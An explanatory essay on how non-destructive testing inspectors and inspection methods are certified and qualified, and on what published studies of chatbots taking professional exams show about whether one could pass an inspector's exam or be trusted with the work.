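# Validating AI for safety-critical inspection and certification, and whether a chatbot could pass the inspector's exam

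## How inspectors and inspection methods earn approval

Non-destructive testing (NDT) means examining a part for flaws, such as cracks, without damaging it. Inspectors use ultrasound, X-rays, magnetic particles, dyes and eyesight to check aircraft, pipelines, pressure vessels and reactors, and most engineering codes require them to be certified first. In July 2023, John Aldrin, of the Illinois firm Computational Tools, suggested in *Materials Evaluation*, the magazine of the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT), that the society could build its own chatbot, a conversational program that uses a large language model to generate text from patterns learned from other text. ASNT would train it on back issues of the magazine, and possibly the handbooks, and keep it behind the society's login. Judging by GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, Aldrin thought "it is clear such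 a tool could pass a Level III exam," the exam for the top grade of inspector.

Aldrin was forecasting a tool that did not exist, and attached conditions to the forecast. ASNT would first have to make sure the answers were consistently correct, as its reviewers do for the handbooks. The chatbot would have to cite its sources so that users could check them, and somebody would need a way to correct bad answers. Aldrin also saw a clear need to validate AI performance comprehensively, and thought the complexity of the algorithms made that much harder.

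His article gave some reasons for caution. When Aldrin asked ChatGPT which articles its answers about NDT were based on, it could not list any. Tyler Lesthaeghe of the University of Dayton Research Institute had asked it to plot dispersion curves, which show how the speed of a wave in a material varies with frequency. ChatGPT wrote working code, supplied property values for the right material and drew the right kind of plot, but the curves were "complete nonsense". Lesthaeghe found that an expert who already knew the solution could coach it to the right output.

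### One weld, from scan to report

An inspector checking a weld between two 20 mm steel plates follows a written procedure that specifies the equipment, the settings, the area to scan and the limits for accepting or rejecting anything found. ASNT bases its ultrasonic exam for Level II inspectors, who do most of this work, on a list of tasks that begins well before the scan. The inspector selects and sets up the equipment, checks it against a known reference, and looks for coatings, awkward geometry or temperatures that could spoil the result.

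The inspector moves a probe along the weld, with a film of gel to carry the sound. The probe sends short pulses into the steel at an angle, and a crack in the path reflects some of the sound back. If sound travels at speed *v* and the echo returns after time *t*, the reflector lies at a distance *s = vt/2* along the beam. Its depth is *d = s* cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the beam and a line straight down into the plate. Shear waves in steel travel at about 3,240 metres per second, so an echo after 20 microseconds comes from about 32 mm along the beam. With a 60-degree probe, the reflector is about 16 mm deep.

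Inspectors call such a signal an indication, because it may or may not come from a flaw. An echo from 16 mm deep, inside the weld, is suspicious. One from 20 mm, the full thickness of the plate, might come from a harmless bead of metal at the root of the weld or from a crack that starts there. The inspector has to decide which, judge whether the reflector is flat like a crack or rounded like a gas pore, compare it with the acceptance limits and write the report. A missed crack stays in service, while a false call, a report of a flaw where there is none, may lead somebody to cut open a sound weld.

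Three grades of staff divide this work. The British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing (BINDT) sets out the British rules for its PCN certification scheme in *General requirements for qualification and PCN certification of NDT personnel* (2025). Level 1 staff may set up equipment, run the test, and record and classify results, but only under supervision and to written instructions. They do not choose the technique or interpret the results. Level 2 staff do both, and they write the instructions that Level 1 staff follow. Level 3 staff establish and validate procedures, interpret codes and decide which methods to use, and they may run a test facility or examine candidates. Americans usually write the levels in Roman numerals, and ASNT's *NDT Certifications* describes Level I as only a job role for trainees, with no certificate.

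A Level III does much of their work on a weld at a desk, before anyone touches the plate, so a written exam is a more reasonable test of that job than of a Level II's.

### What a candidate has to supply

The British scheme follows ISO 9712, the international standard for certifying NDT personnel. For an ultrasonic inspector, training takes 8 days for Level 1, 10 more for Level 2 and 5 more for Level 3, and an instructor must teach the practical part face to face. The inspector also needs 45 days of supervised experience for Level 1, a further 135 for Level 2, and 450 to go from Level 2 to Level 3 (270 with a degree in NDT). Every year the inspector must show that they can read very small print (Jaeger number 1) from at least 30 cm, and every five years they must take a test for colours or shades of grey.

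A Level 2 candidate in ultrasonics answers 40 questions on the principles of the method and at least 30 on its use in a particular sector. The candidate then inspects specimens that contain flaws and writes an instruction for testing one of them. Recorded data can replace some of the specimens, but at least one must be physical. Examiners may not use specimens that candidates have trained on. The pass mark is 70% for each part and each specimen, so a high written score cannot make up for failing one specimen.

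Level 3 candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions on materials, the certification rules and four inspection methods, then 50 more on their chosen method and its application. They also have up to six hours to draft an inspection procedure. They need either a Level 2 certificate or a pass in the Level 2 practical exam.

Certificates last five years at most, and a Level 3 must prove continued practical competence to renew. Some schemes check more often. In the CSWIP scheme, run by TWI Certification, rules that took effect in January 2026 require holders to supply verified work logs every 12 months or their certificates become invalid, according to CSWIP's *A summary of the updates to ISO 9712* (2025). BINDT treats a valid certificate as evidence of general competence at the time of the exam, not as permission to work, and leaves it to the employer to authorise the holder for a particular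 job.

### Who issues the certificate, and whether anyone watches the candidate inspect

American industry has mostly relied on employers to certify inspectors. ASNT published the first edition of SNT-TC-1A in 1968 as a recommended practice under which each employer writes its own rules for qualifying and certifying its staff. ASNT lists the elements as training hours, experience, and physical, written and practical exams, and the employer decides the details. OneStopNDT's *ISO 9712 vs SNT-TC-1A* (2026), a trade article, gives the example of a stainless steel fastener company that needs only one kind of dye inspection and can write rules for that technique alone. The drawbacks are that the certificate typically lapses when the inspector changes employer, and that some employers apply their rules more rigorously than others. Under ISO 9712, an independent body certifies inspectors, who keep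 their certificates when they change employer.

ASNT itself examines and certifies Level IIIs, many of whom then oversee employers' SNT-TC-1A programmes, so the exam Aldrin had in mind doesn't fit either arrangement exactly.

| | Employer-based (SNT-TC-1A) | Central (ISO 9712, as BINDT applies it) | ASNT NDT Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who certifies | The employer | An independent body | ASNT |
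| Hands-on test | Yes, on the employer's terms | Yes; Level 3 candidates need the Level 2 practical | None |
| Pass mark | The employer's rules fix it | 70% in every part | Typically 70% to 80% |
| Renewal | The employer's rules fix it | Every five years | Every five years |

The "None" in that table matters for the chatbot because ASNT lists no practical exam for a first certificate, only the Basic exam and at least one Method exam, both taken on a computer. In its comparison of programmes, ASNT says only that the ASNT NDT programme "does not include the same practical exam components" as ASNT 9712, which it runs to meet the international standard. That wording might allow for a different practical test, but none appears among the Level III requirements. At Level II, ASNT expressly leaves the eyesight and practical tests to the employer.

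An inspector who has the ASNT NDT Level III certificate in ultrasonics and wants the ASNT 9712 certificate still has to meet further requirements. ASNT requires the inspector to take a supplementary written exam, prepare a procedure, and pass practical exams on welds and on castings or forgings.

The written exam is still carefully designed. Committees of certified experts review the multiple-choice questions, and ASNT sets pass marks with one of two standard techniques. In the Angoff method, a panel estimates how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each question correctly, and those estimates add up to the pass mark. The alternative, item response theory, is a statistical model of how the chance of a right answer rises with ability. ASNT says all the reference material behind the questions is publicly available, which helps human candidates and means a chatbot's developer could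 obtain the same texts for training.

Applicants for ASNT Level III certification need documented work experience as well as a passing exam score. ASNT requires signed proof of experience at Level II or a comparable grade: 12 months for applicants with an engineering or physical science degree, 24 months for those with two years of such study, and 48 months for those with no college education. Renewal without a new exam requires 36 months of active Level III work in each five-year period, plus 25 points for professional activity. The multiple-choice exam was meant only to supplement this work record, which a chatbot does not have.

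Employers don't treat the score as sufficient either. According to the trade publication Quality Magazine, employers who give credit for the ASNT Level III exams typically still set their own general, specific and practical exams. Los Alamos National Laboratory may accept an ASNT certificate in place of its general exam, but its rules also provide for specific and practical exams for Level III staff.

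ASNT now doubts that time on the job is enough to prove an inspector's competence, a question the nuclear industry argued over forty years ago. *Leading What's Next*, ASNT's plan for SNT-TC-1A, last updated in August 2026, proposes to shift qualification towards demonstrated performance while keeping training and experience as the foundation. ASNT has not changed any requirements so far.

### Why nuclear regulators wanted a demonstration

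Appendix VII of Section XI of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler and pressure vessel code requires ultrasonic examiners in US nuclear plants to complete training and experience hours and pass written exams. The hours have always been imprecise evidence. *Technical Basis for Nondestructive Examination Experience Requirements for ASME Section XI* (2021), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), explains that an old rule let an examiner who spent a 12-hour day on four methods, three hours on each, log 12 hours for each method, or 48 in total. EPRI worked through the job skill by skill with industry experts and concluded that a Level I examiner needs 542 more hours to reach Level II, and a Level II examiner 1,246 more to reach Level III. EPRI has an interest in the result because its member utilities would gain from a lighter requirement, but its estimate does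 tie the hours to particular skills.

Regulators lost confidence in the nuclear industry's inspections because they missed cracks. The code at that time prescribed in detail how to carry out an ultrasonic inspection, but inspectors could follow it and still miss defects. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) cites field examinations that missed defects in piping and pressure vessels, along with round-robin tests, in which different teams inspect the same specimens. Much of the trouble was stress corrosion cracking in the pipes of boiling water reactors. Carl Latiolais, who leads EPRI's work in this area, recalls in EPRI Journal's *Building the Future of Nuclear Inspections on a Powerful Legacy* (2026) that regulators were about to force plants to shut down until they repaired or replaced the components.

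In October 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission met the industry in Rockville, Maryland, to discuss a draft document on qualification. Industry experts then wrote new code rules, which ASME published in 1989 as Appendix VIII. The rules are based on performance demonstration, in which inspectors, procedures and equipment have to find and size flaws in mock-ups that resemble real components. The size and position of each flaw are known, but the trial is blind, so the inspector does not know where the flaws are. Utilities had until 1997 to comply fully. EPRI runs the programme for them in Charlotte, North Carolina. EPRI Journal reports more than 700 mock-ups there and over 20,000 qualifications, for more than 1,000 people and 100 procedures.

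In this setting, qualification is the formal demonstration that a person, a procedure or a whole inspection system can do a stated job. Certification is a written statement that a person or product has met set requirements. ASNT complains that the trade uses the two words interchangeably. The confusion matters more when the inspection system includes software, because an inspector's certificate doesn't show whether the software works.

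European nuclear operators treat an inspection's procedure, equipment and personnel as separate parts of qualification. The *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), allows an independent panel to assess them in any combination. A plant that replaces its analysis software might need to requalify the equipment and procedure while its inspectors keep their ordinary certificates. If the job requires more of inspectors than those certificates cover, the panel can add a test for it.

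The European method combines trials with a technical justification, a written argument that draws on physics, validated mathematical models, laboratory work and field experience. The trials use deliberately flawed test pieces and may be blind or open. In an open trial, the inspector knows about the flaws beforehand. ENIQ recommends a technical justification in every case because it is often impractical to make enough flawed specimens to prove detection by statistics alone. For example, if a system finds the cracks in a test piece that lie at 10 degrees to the surface, a validated model of the sound beam can support the claim that it would also find cracks at 15 degrees. Without that reasoning, the trial provides little evidence about cracks other than those in the test piece.

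ENIQ reserves qualification for inspections that are difficult, use a new technique, or would have dangerous or expensive consequences if performed poorly. AI software will often meet more than one of these criteria, and ENIQ has written separate recommendations for systems that contain machine learning.

### Two kinds of AI tool

The AI already used in reactor inspection is a machine-learning model, not a chatbot. Engineers fit its decision rule to example data, and it then reads the recorded echoes and flags regions for an inspector to review. EPRI Journal reports that, in one field trial on data from a reactor vessel head, this screening cut the material for review from roughly 7 km to about 140 m, with no loss of quality compared with a fully manual review. The technology is now qualified for use at Ringhals 3 and 4 in Sweden and supports inspection oversight at three US plants. EPRI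 helped develop it and is describing its own results. The trial left the inspector with 2% of the data, so the method's safety depends on whether the other 98% contains any real flaws.

A chatbot of the kind Aldrin proposed answers written questions with text, so it would never receive an echo from the weld. On the weld job, it might help a Level III draft the procedure or explain a clause in the code to a Level II who is unsure about an acceptance limit. It could state a wrong limit, invent a source or omit a step from a plausible procedure, and these errors could affect every weld that inspectors test to that procedure.

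The two tools therefore need different tests. The natural test for the data-reading model is a blind trial on both sound specimens and specimens with known flaws, in which the examiners count misses and false calls. Multiple-choice questions could not replace it. An exam is a sensible start for the chatbot, and chatbots have already been tested on many professional exams. But Aldrin's first condition was that the answers be consistently correct, and at a pass mark of 80%, a candidate can get one question in five wrong and still become a Level III.

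## How chatbots have scored on professional examinations

Aldrin's claim that a chatbot could pass the Level III exam is still a forecast. No one appears to have published a test of a chatbot on ASNT's exam or on the other well-known American inspection exams: the American Petroleum Institute's API 510, 570 and 653, for inspectors of pressure vessels, piping and storage tanks, and the American Welding Society's exam for Certified Welding Inspectors.

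Noever and Ciolino (2023), in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 short tests for 1,149 certifications, most of them in computing, and reported that GPT-3 passed 39% of them at a pass mark of 70%. GPT-3.5 also passed a test for what they call aviation inspectors, but the questions were apparently synthetic. The survey's other results are weak evidence too, because its 5,197 practice questions were spread over about 1,100 exams, fewer than five each on average. On a test of four questions with four options each, random guessing gets at least three right, enough to pass, about 5% of the time, and one lucky guess adds 25 percentage points. On the practice test for quality engineers, GPT-3 scored 100% and the newer GPT-3.5 scored 75%.

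Researchers have run more careful tests in other professions. Their scores depend heavily on how they set up the exam.

### Giving a written exam to a model

Researchers test chatbots with questions and answer keys that may come from past papers, study guides or practice sites. If the same questions were in a model's training text, it may answer correctly from recall. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) built each 50-question paper in one of its reactor operator exams by copying 40 questions from a published bank, modifying five others and writing five new ones. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, had to remove 711 questions from that bank before they could train a model on it and test the model on past papers, because the wording matched questions in those papers.

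*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by testing three models on a new exam, the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The models took it after the human candidates had finished, under the same time limits, and the team had not seen the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 74%, compared with 88.4% on earlier years' exams with the same set-up. The team thinks a difference in difficulty, which the examiners had mentioned, may explain much of the gap. But the team had also chosen that set-up because it did best on the earlier exams, which would inflate the earlier score.

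The next choice is the prompt, which contains the instructions, the question and the answer options. In *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a group of models Korean licensing questions twice, once with instructions in English and once in Korean. Most scores changed by less than 2%, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell from 58% with English instructions to 29% with Korean ones. It kept ending its replies with a stock English phrase instead of following the Korean instructions, so some of the drop may not be due to gaps in its knowledge.

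Testers must also decide how to present drawings. Hwang and colleagues gave them to the model as images. Hong and colleagues tested models on text alone, so their annotators described the images in words where they could. On an inspection exam, such descriptions would help the model a lot, because an ultrasonic display is much easier to read once somebody has described what is on it.

Researchers can also give the model reference material through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of texts and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored 72% on the Polish exam without retrieval and 84% with a simple search of the statutes. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet dropped from 64% to 54% when given the same passages. The human candidates did not have the statutes, and the examiners suspected that a person who did would have scored perfectly.

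Chatbots normally generate their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Hwang and colleagues switched the randomness off. Hong and colleagues left some on for models that reason at length before answering, which makes a single run less repeatable. Time limits can also affect scores. The elaborate search system that Karp and colleagues used made so many calls to Claude that it hit the provider's rate limit, and Claude submitted only 30 of its 50 answers within the hour. It got 20 right, which was two-thirds of the answers it submitted but gave it an official score of 40%.

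A program then marks the answers by looking for the chosen letter. Hwang and colleagues counted a reply with no recognisable letter as wrong, just as the NRC treats a blank. The answer key can also be at fault. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, print a study-guide question that OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong, about the premium for a bond on a $2,755,000 project. The price schedule has three tiers:

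- $12 per $1,000 on the first $5,000
- $6,000 plus $7.25 per $1,000 on the next $2 million
- $20,500 plus $5.75 per $1,000 on the next $2.5 million

The official answer, $45,373, is the sum of all these charges. But $20,500 equals $6,000 plus the $14,500 due on the full middle tier, so it looks like a running total, and the answer key seems to count the same money more than once. The first tier was probably meant to be $500,000, which gives the $6,000 at $12 per $1,000. On that reading, the premium is about $21,970, which is not among the options. GPT-4o picked the nearest option, but its working was also wrong because it left out the fixed amounts.

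Finally, researchers need something to compare the score with. Most use the pass mark, but the most famous result was a percentile. In 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the American Uniform Bar Examination at about the 90th percentile of human candidates, a figure that Hwang and colleagues still cite. Karp and colleagues recount that later re-evaluations matched GPT-4's score to the official distribution more conservatively and put it nearer the 40th to 60th percentile. A percentile depends on the group the candidate is compared with. The same score might beat 90 out of 100 candidates at a sitting full of people who failed last time, but only 55 out of 100 first-time candidates.

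### The reactor operator exam

The reactor operator study is the closest of these tests to Aldrin's proposal, because Hwang and colleagues trained a model on technical texts and judged it by a regulator's own pass mark. The NRC licenses American reactor operators. Until 2021 it gave candidates the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge about plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. Candidates needed 80%, with no rounding up. Hwang and colleagues used all 14 papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, one a year for each of the two American reactor types (pressurised water and boiling water), which gave them 697 usable questions.

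The researchers tested Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download. It has 31 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is small enough to run on one workstation. They chose it because nuclear plants often can't send their documents to an outside company. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models would do on the same exam papers.

Without modification, Gemma answered 51.94% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exam papers. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The team then tried two remedies, separately and together.

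One was fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrower set of examples. The team gave a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, 3,577 questions from the NRC's bank with the right answers, and told it to explain each answer step by step. They then trained Gemma to reproduce the explanations.

The other was retrieval from seven volumes of the US Department of Energy's handbooks, which the NRC recommends to candidates. The team split the handbooks in two ways, every 1,000 characters or at the section headings, and added as many as four matching pieces to each question. They also trained two versions of Gemma on examples that included retrieved passages, to teach the models to use them.

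| Set-up | Correct answers | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no handbooks | 51.94% | 0 |
| Original model, fixed-length pieces | 62.27% | 0 |
| Original model, pieces by section | 64.56% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, no handbooks | 75.61% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned, fixed-length pieces | 79.77% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned, pieces by section | 77.62% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages, fixed-length pieces | 77.47% | 5 |
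| Fine-tuned with passages, pieces by section | 75.47% | 4 |

Fine-tuning alone added almost 24 points, compared with about 10 for retrieval with fixed-length pieces. Together they added about 28, less than the sum of their separate gains, probably because Gemma had already learned much of the handbooks' content from the bank questions.

Eight passes in 14 is roughly what to expect from a candidate whose ability is exactly at the 80% pass mark. If a candidate has an 80% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least 40 out of 50 is about 58%. To pass 19 times out of 20, the candidate would have to answer about 87% of questions correctly. Hwang and colleagues say that they do not claim the model passes the NRC exam, and that nobody would call a person who passed eight sittings out of 14 reliably qualified. On one of the 2017 exam papers,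 their best version of the model failed with 39 of 49 usable questions right, or 79.6%.

Marking each paper separately also changed where the model appeared weak. Across all questions, the best version scored slightly higher on pressurised water reactors (80.23%) than on boiling water reactors (79.31%), but it passed only three of the seven pressurised water papers and five of the seven boiling water ones. Its boiling water average was lowered by a poor result on the March 2015 paper. The fine-tuned model scored 68% on that paper, more than 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model did only slightly worse than usual. The team concluded that the paper was not especially hard and that the training questions had probably neglected some of its topics. They warn that a model's answers show no drop in confidence on such topics. A chatbot trained on back issues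 of *Materials Evaluation* could have similar gaps on exam subjects that the magazine seldom covered.

Training also did not help with diagrams, which matters because inspectors' work involves a lot of visual examination. The original model answered 71% of the 136 questions with figures correctly, and the best version answered 68%. On text-only questions, the score rose from 47% to 83%. Only the text-only score improved because the team had trained only the part of the model that handles language, and the search system supplied only text.

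The paper lists other limits. The exam covered general principles and left out plant regulations, technical specifications and emergency procedures. To get a licence, a human candidate also had to pass a written exam on a particular plant and an operating test. The team trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points between the fine-tuned versions may be due to chance. Their matching of test questions to training questions had also missed some reworded ones. When they dropped 93 test questions that closely resembled training questions, the score barely changed, at 79.80%, and the model passed nine papers instead of eight. They recommend such a system only as an assistant to a licensed operator, since even the best version got about one question in five wrong.

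### Good averages and failed parts

Many professional exams set a minimum score for each part as well as for the total. Hong and colleagues tested AI models on 2,822 questions from recent exams for 14 Korean licences, from physician to customs broker, and applied the official pass rules. Most of these licences require at least 40% in every subject and 60% overall. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy, 78.1%, and passed 10 of the 14 exams. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, scored 77.7% and passed 12. Three other models scored over 85% on the pharmacists' exam but failed it because they scored below the minimum on the part about Korean law.

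The British inspection scheme is stricter than that, because it requires 70% in every part. A hypothetical Level 3 candidate who scored 95% on the general questions, 90% on the ultrasonics questions and 55% on the written procedure would average 80% and fail. Another who scored 74%, 72% and 71% would average just over 72% and pass. A researcher who published only the averages would rank the failing candidate above the passing one. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) raises a similar concern, that a model could reach the 65% pass mark through the questions that carry the most marks while doing poorly on the rest.

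Models did much worse on Korean law than on legal questions translated from an American benchmark, while the gap in medicine was small. Inspection could show a gap like the one in law, because codes and certification rules differ between countries, though the physics of ultrasound is the same everywhere. A good score on ASNT's exam might therefore not carry over to the British one.

Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 a total of 689 questions from the official study guides for four American certifications in construction management. GPT-4o got 82% right and Claude 83%. Two of the exams commonly use a pass mark of 70%, and the other two have no fixed mark. At one sitting of the entry-level exam in 2024, only 34% of human candidates passed, but the comparison favors the models because the people took a live exam and the models answered study-guide questions. Both models scored about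 77% on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, compared with 86% on single-step questions. Each got only four of the nine questions with figures right, though nine questions are too few to prove much.

By late 2026, the developers of all these models had released much stronger ones. On the exams that Noever and Ciolino picked out as the hardest, the typical score of OpenAI's models rose from about 40% to about 100% within a few years. The Korean and construction figures are therefore a poor guide to which questions a current chatbot would get wrong, but the arithmetic of minimum marks applies to any model.

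### When the candidate has to write

In the second part of the Polish exam, candidates get two hours to write a judgment on an invented dispute. To pass, they need 50 points out of 100 and must avoid fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues submitted judgments by GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, to the jury of the official exam. They also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis of the case.

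| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by the jury | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% (out of time) | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

The jury failed all three and said that fundamental errors would have disqualified them in any case. Every model got zero for its use of legal provisions, even though the search system had supplied precedents that the human candidates did not have. Claude cited articles that do not exist. Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal it was deciding. GPT-4.1 came closest to the style of a professional document. The jury at first thought its work was sound, but found on a closer reading that it had invented a legal problem.

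Karp and colleagues describe a similar split in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but did badly at drafting a petition. The nearest equivalent to the petition in inspection is the procedure that British Level 3 candidates draft. ASNT's exam is multiple-choice, so a chatbot could do well on it without writing a procedure.

A chatbot could mark those documents faster and more cheaply than expert examiners, but in the Polish test GPT-4o's marking would have passed all three candidates. It gave each judgment 28 points out of 30 for legal provisions, where the jury gave none, and its scores for the best and worst judgments were only five points apart. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one may well mark better. Until somebody shows that a newer model agrees with expert examiners, people qualified to write inspection procedures will need to mark those a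 chatbot writes.

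## What a pass shows about competence and what it leaves untested

A chatbot that scored 82% on ASNT's ultrasonics exam would clear the typical pass mark of 70% to 80%. Whether anyone should then trust it with a Level III's desk work depends on the exam's construct validity, which is how well the exam measures the ability it is used to judge. Kearns explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025) that psychologists needed this concept because they study things, such as personality traits, that nobody can observe directly. Competence can't be observed directly either. An employer can watch an inspector scan one weld, but wants to know how well the inspector will scan welds over the next five years, and nobody will cut most of those open to check.

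Michael Kane, an American specialist in educational measurement, argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that anyone who relies on a test should write out the reasoning from score to decision and then look for its weakest step. For an ultrasonics exam, the steps are:

- **Scoring:** the candidate's answers deserved 82%.
- **Generalisation:** the candidate would score about the same on other questions from the syllabus.
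- **Extrapolation:** candidates with that score do the job well.
- **Decision:** the score is good enough reason to issue the certificate, given the harm a wrong decision could do.

The argument that a pass shows competence fails if any one of its steps fails. For example, an exam on the history of ultrasound could have perfect marking and thousands of questions and still be useless for choosing inspectors.

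AI researchers often leave this reasoning unstated. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks on which researchers compare language models, from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The benchmarks' creators had defined the ability they wanted to measure in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. ASNT's exam compares well with most of these benchmarks, because ASNT publishes what the exam covers and has experts review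 the questions.

### Suspect answers and leaked questions

A multiple-choice exam is easy to mark if the answer key is right. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* shows one way to find doubtful questions. The study tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies people who test software. Every model got the same 15 questions wrong. One was about the typical input device for games, and the official answer was a touch screen, so a candidate who chose the joystick lost the mark. Other questions needed several steps of reasoning or specialist knowledge of casino systems. Some of the errors were therefore probably real gaps in reasoning or knowledge, but examiners should still check any question that every candidate misses.

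Only two of the models reached the 65% pass mark on all 30 exams: a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 dated August 2025, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers also tested the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI was then offering as the latest, which they describe as the same underlying model with minor changes. That version scored 64.2% on the exam for testers of gambling software, where the August version scored 67.5%. The difference was between one and two questions out of 40, so it passed 29 exams instead of 30. On the exam about testing with generative AI, the same two versions scored 94.9% and 71.7%. That is a large gap for a minor change, and some of it may have had nothing to do with knowledge of software testing. The researchers also left out the essay questions in the expert-level exams, so a model that passed one of those had passed only the multiple-choice part.

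The sample exams were on a public website, and any of the 60 models could have trained on them. Researchers call this contamination.

To test whether the two best models had merely memorised the answers, the researchers took questions that each had answered correctly and changed them in six ways. This produced 515 altered questions per model, about 86 for each kind of change. GPT-5 answered 93.6% of them correctly and Gemini 91.5%, down from 100% on the originals.

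| Change to the question | Wrong answers, GPT-5 | Wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms substituted | 3 | 8 |
| One neutral sentence added | 4 | 7 |
| Several neutral sentences added | 5 | 8 |
| Answer options reordered | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant options added | 5 | 7 |
| All options replaced, "none of the above" added | 12 | 8 |

The change in the last row makes "none of the above" the right answer, so it does more than reword the question. Without that change, GPT-5 got about 95% right and Gemini about 92%. Even those drops may overstate the effect of rewording, because the researchers kept only questions that the models got right the first time, which would include some lucky answers. They don't report asking the original questions again unchanged. GPT-5 would probably have missed a few of those too, because users can't switch off the randomness in its replies.

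The small drop does not rule out memorisation either. In one of the altered questions, "Which of the following statements is true" became "Which of the given claims is true". Someone who had memorised the original would still recognise that question, and so might a model.

A better check is to change a fact that changes the right answer. For example, an echo that returns after 20 microseconds through a 60-degree probe comes from a reflector about 16 mm deep. With a 70-degree probe, the same echo would come from about 11 mm. A candidate who has memorized the answer will still choose 16, while one who can do the calculation will choose 11. Exam writers like 60 degrees because its cosine is exactly one half, which makes the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point to a similar weakness in a mathematics exam that bans calculators. They note that its questions use easy numbers, so a good score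 does not predict how a model will do with awkward ones.

Testers have other ways to look for leaks. A model's developer can search the training text for the exam questions, though a search for matching words will miss a paraphrase. Outsiders usually can't see that text, but they can give a model the first half of a question and check whether it supplies the rest word for word. They can also compare the model's scores on old exams with its score on an exam written after its training ended. A lower score on the new exam, like GPT-4.1's on the 2025 Polish exam, could mean that the old exams leaked or that the new one was harder. If human candidates' scores on the same exams fell by as much, difficulty would be the more likely explanation.

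ASNT keeps its live questions secret, so it is better placed than most to test a model on questions it hasn't seen in training. But if ASNT sent its question bank to a company's chatbot over the internet, the company would have the questions, and ASNT would have to rely on a contract to keep them out of the next model's training. Running a downloadable model on ASNT's own computers would be safer, although the strongest models can't be downloaded.

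### Abilities that come together in people

Employers use written exams partly because people who know the material have usually also developed abilities that the exam doesn't measure directly. A candidate for Level III has spent years around the work. Someone who can explain on paper why a sound beam may miss a crack that runs parallel to it has probably also run out of gel halfway along a pipe, struggled with a probe that wouldn't sit flat, and discovered that the drawing was wrong. They have usually had their eyesight tested. They are also likely to stop when a part looks odd, for instance when they find a repair patch that isn't in the records.

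A chatbot can have the knowledge without the other parts of competence. It learned about probes from text, and unless somebody connects it to a camera or a scanner, its only information about the part being inspected is what the user types. If the user doesn't mention a repair patch, the chatbot cannot detect it.

Kearns gives a statistical reason to be careful about applying assumptions about people to models. Psychologists infer a smaller number of underlying abilities from how scores on many tests rise and fall together across a population. When researchers apply the same method to language models, the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for model size, because bigger models do better at almost everything. That pattern doesn't show that one particular model's skills will develop together. In the reactor operator study, further training made Gemma much better at text-only questions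 but no better at questions with figures. A trainee who learned that much reactor theory would normally get better at reading the diagrams too.

The same difficulty affects the pass mark. In the Angoff method, ASNT's experts imagine a barely competent person taking the exam. Reaching an 80% pass mark therefore means something like knowing as much as the weakest person they would accept, and that person also has a work record. ASNT could give a chatbot the same questions and pass mark, but the experts' judgement would not apply to it.

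Passing the written exam at least shows that a person isn't grossly ignorant of the codes and the physics. If ASNT used fresh questions and changed some of the numbers, a chatbot that scored 95% would have shown that it knows most of what is in the books, which is useful in a tool for looking things up. A fail would be even more informative, because nobody should let a chatbot that can't pass the written exam draft a procedure. But no examining body has ever treated a pass as sufficient, because certification also relies heavily on other requirements, and those don't exist yet for chatbots.

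Practical tests measure whether a candidate can find flaws, which a written exam leaves untested. The American Welding Society (AWS) describes one for ultrasonic inspectors that combines the detection rating *D* and the false-indication rating *F* in a single score, *R* = ½(1 + *D* − *F*). The candidate needs an *R* of at least 0.90, a *D* of at least 0.87 and an *F* of no more than 0.15. A candidate with a *D* of exactly 0.87 therefore needs an *F* of no more than 0.07 to pass. Any chatbot could learn this formula, but knowing it does not help a candidate find flaws.

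### When somebody else has to use the answer

In an inspection company, an inspector would describe a problem to the chatbot, read the reply and act on it. Researchers who give an exam directly to the model don't test any of these steps.

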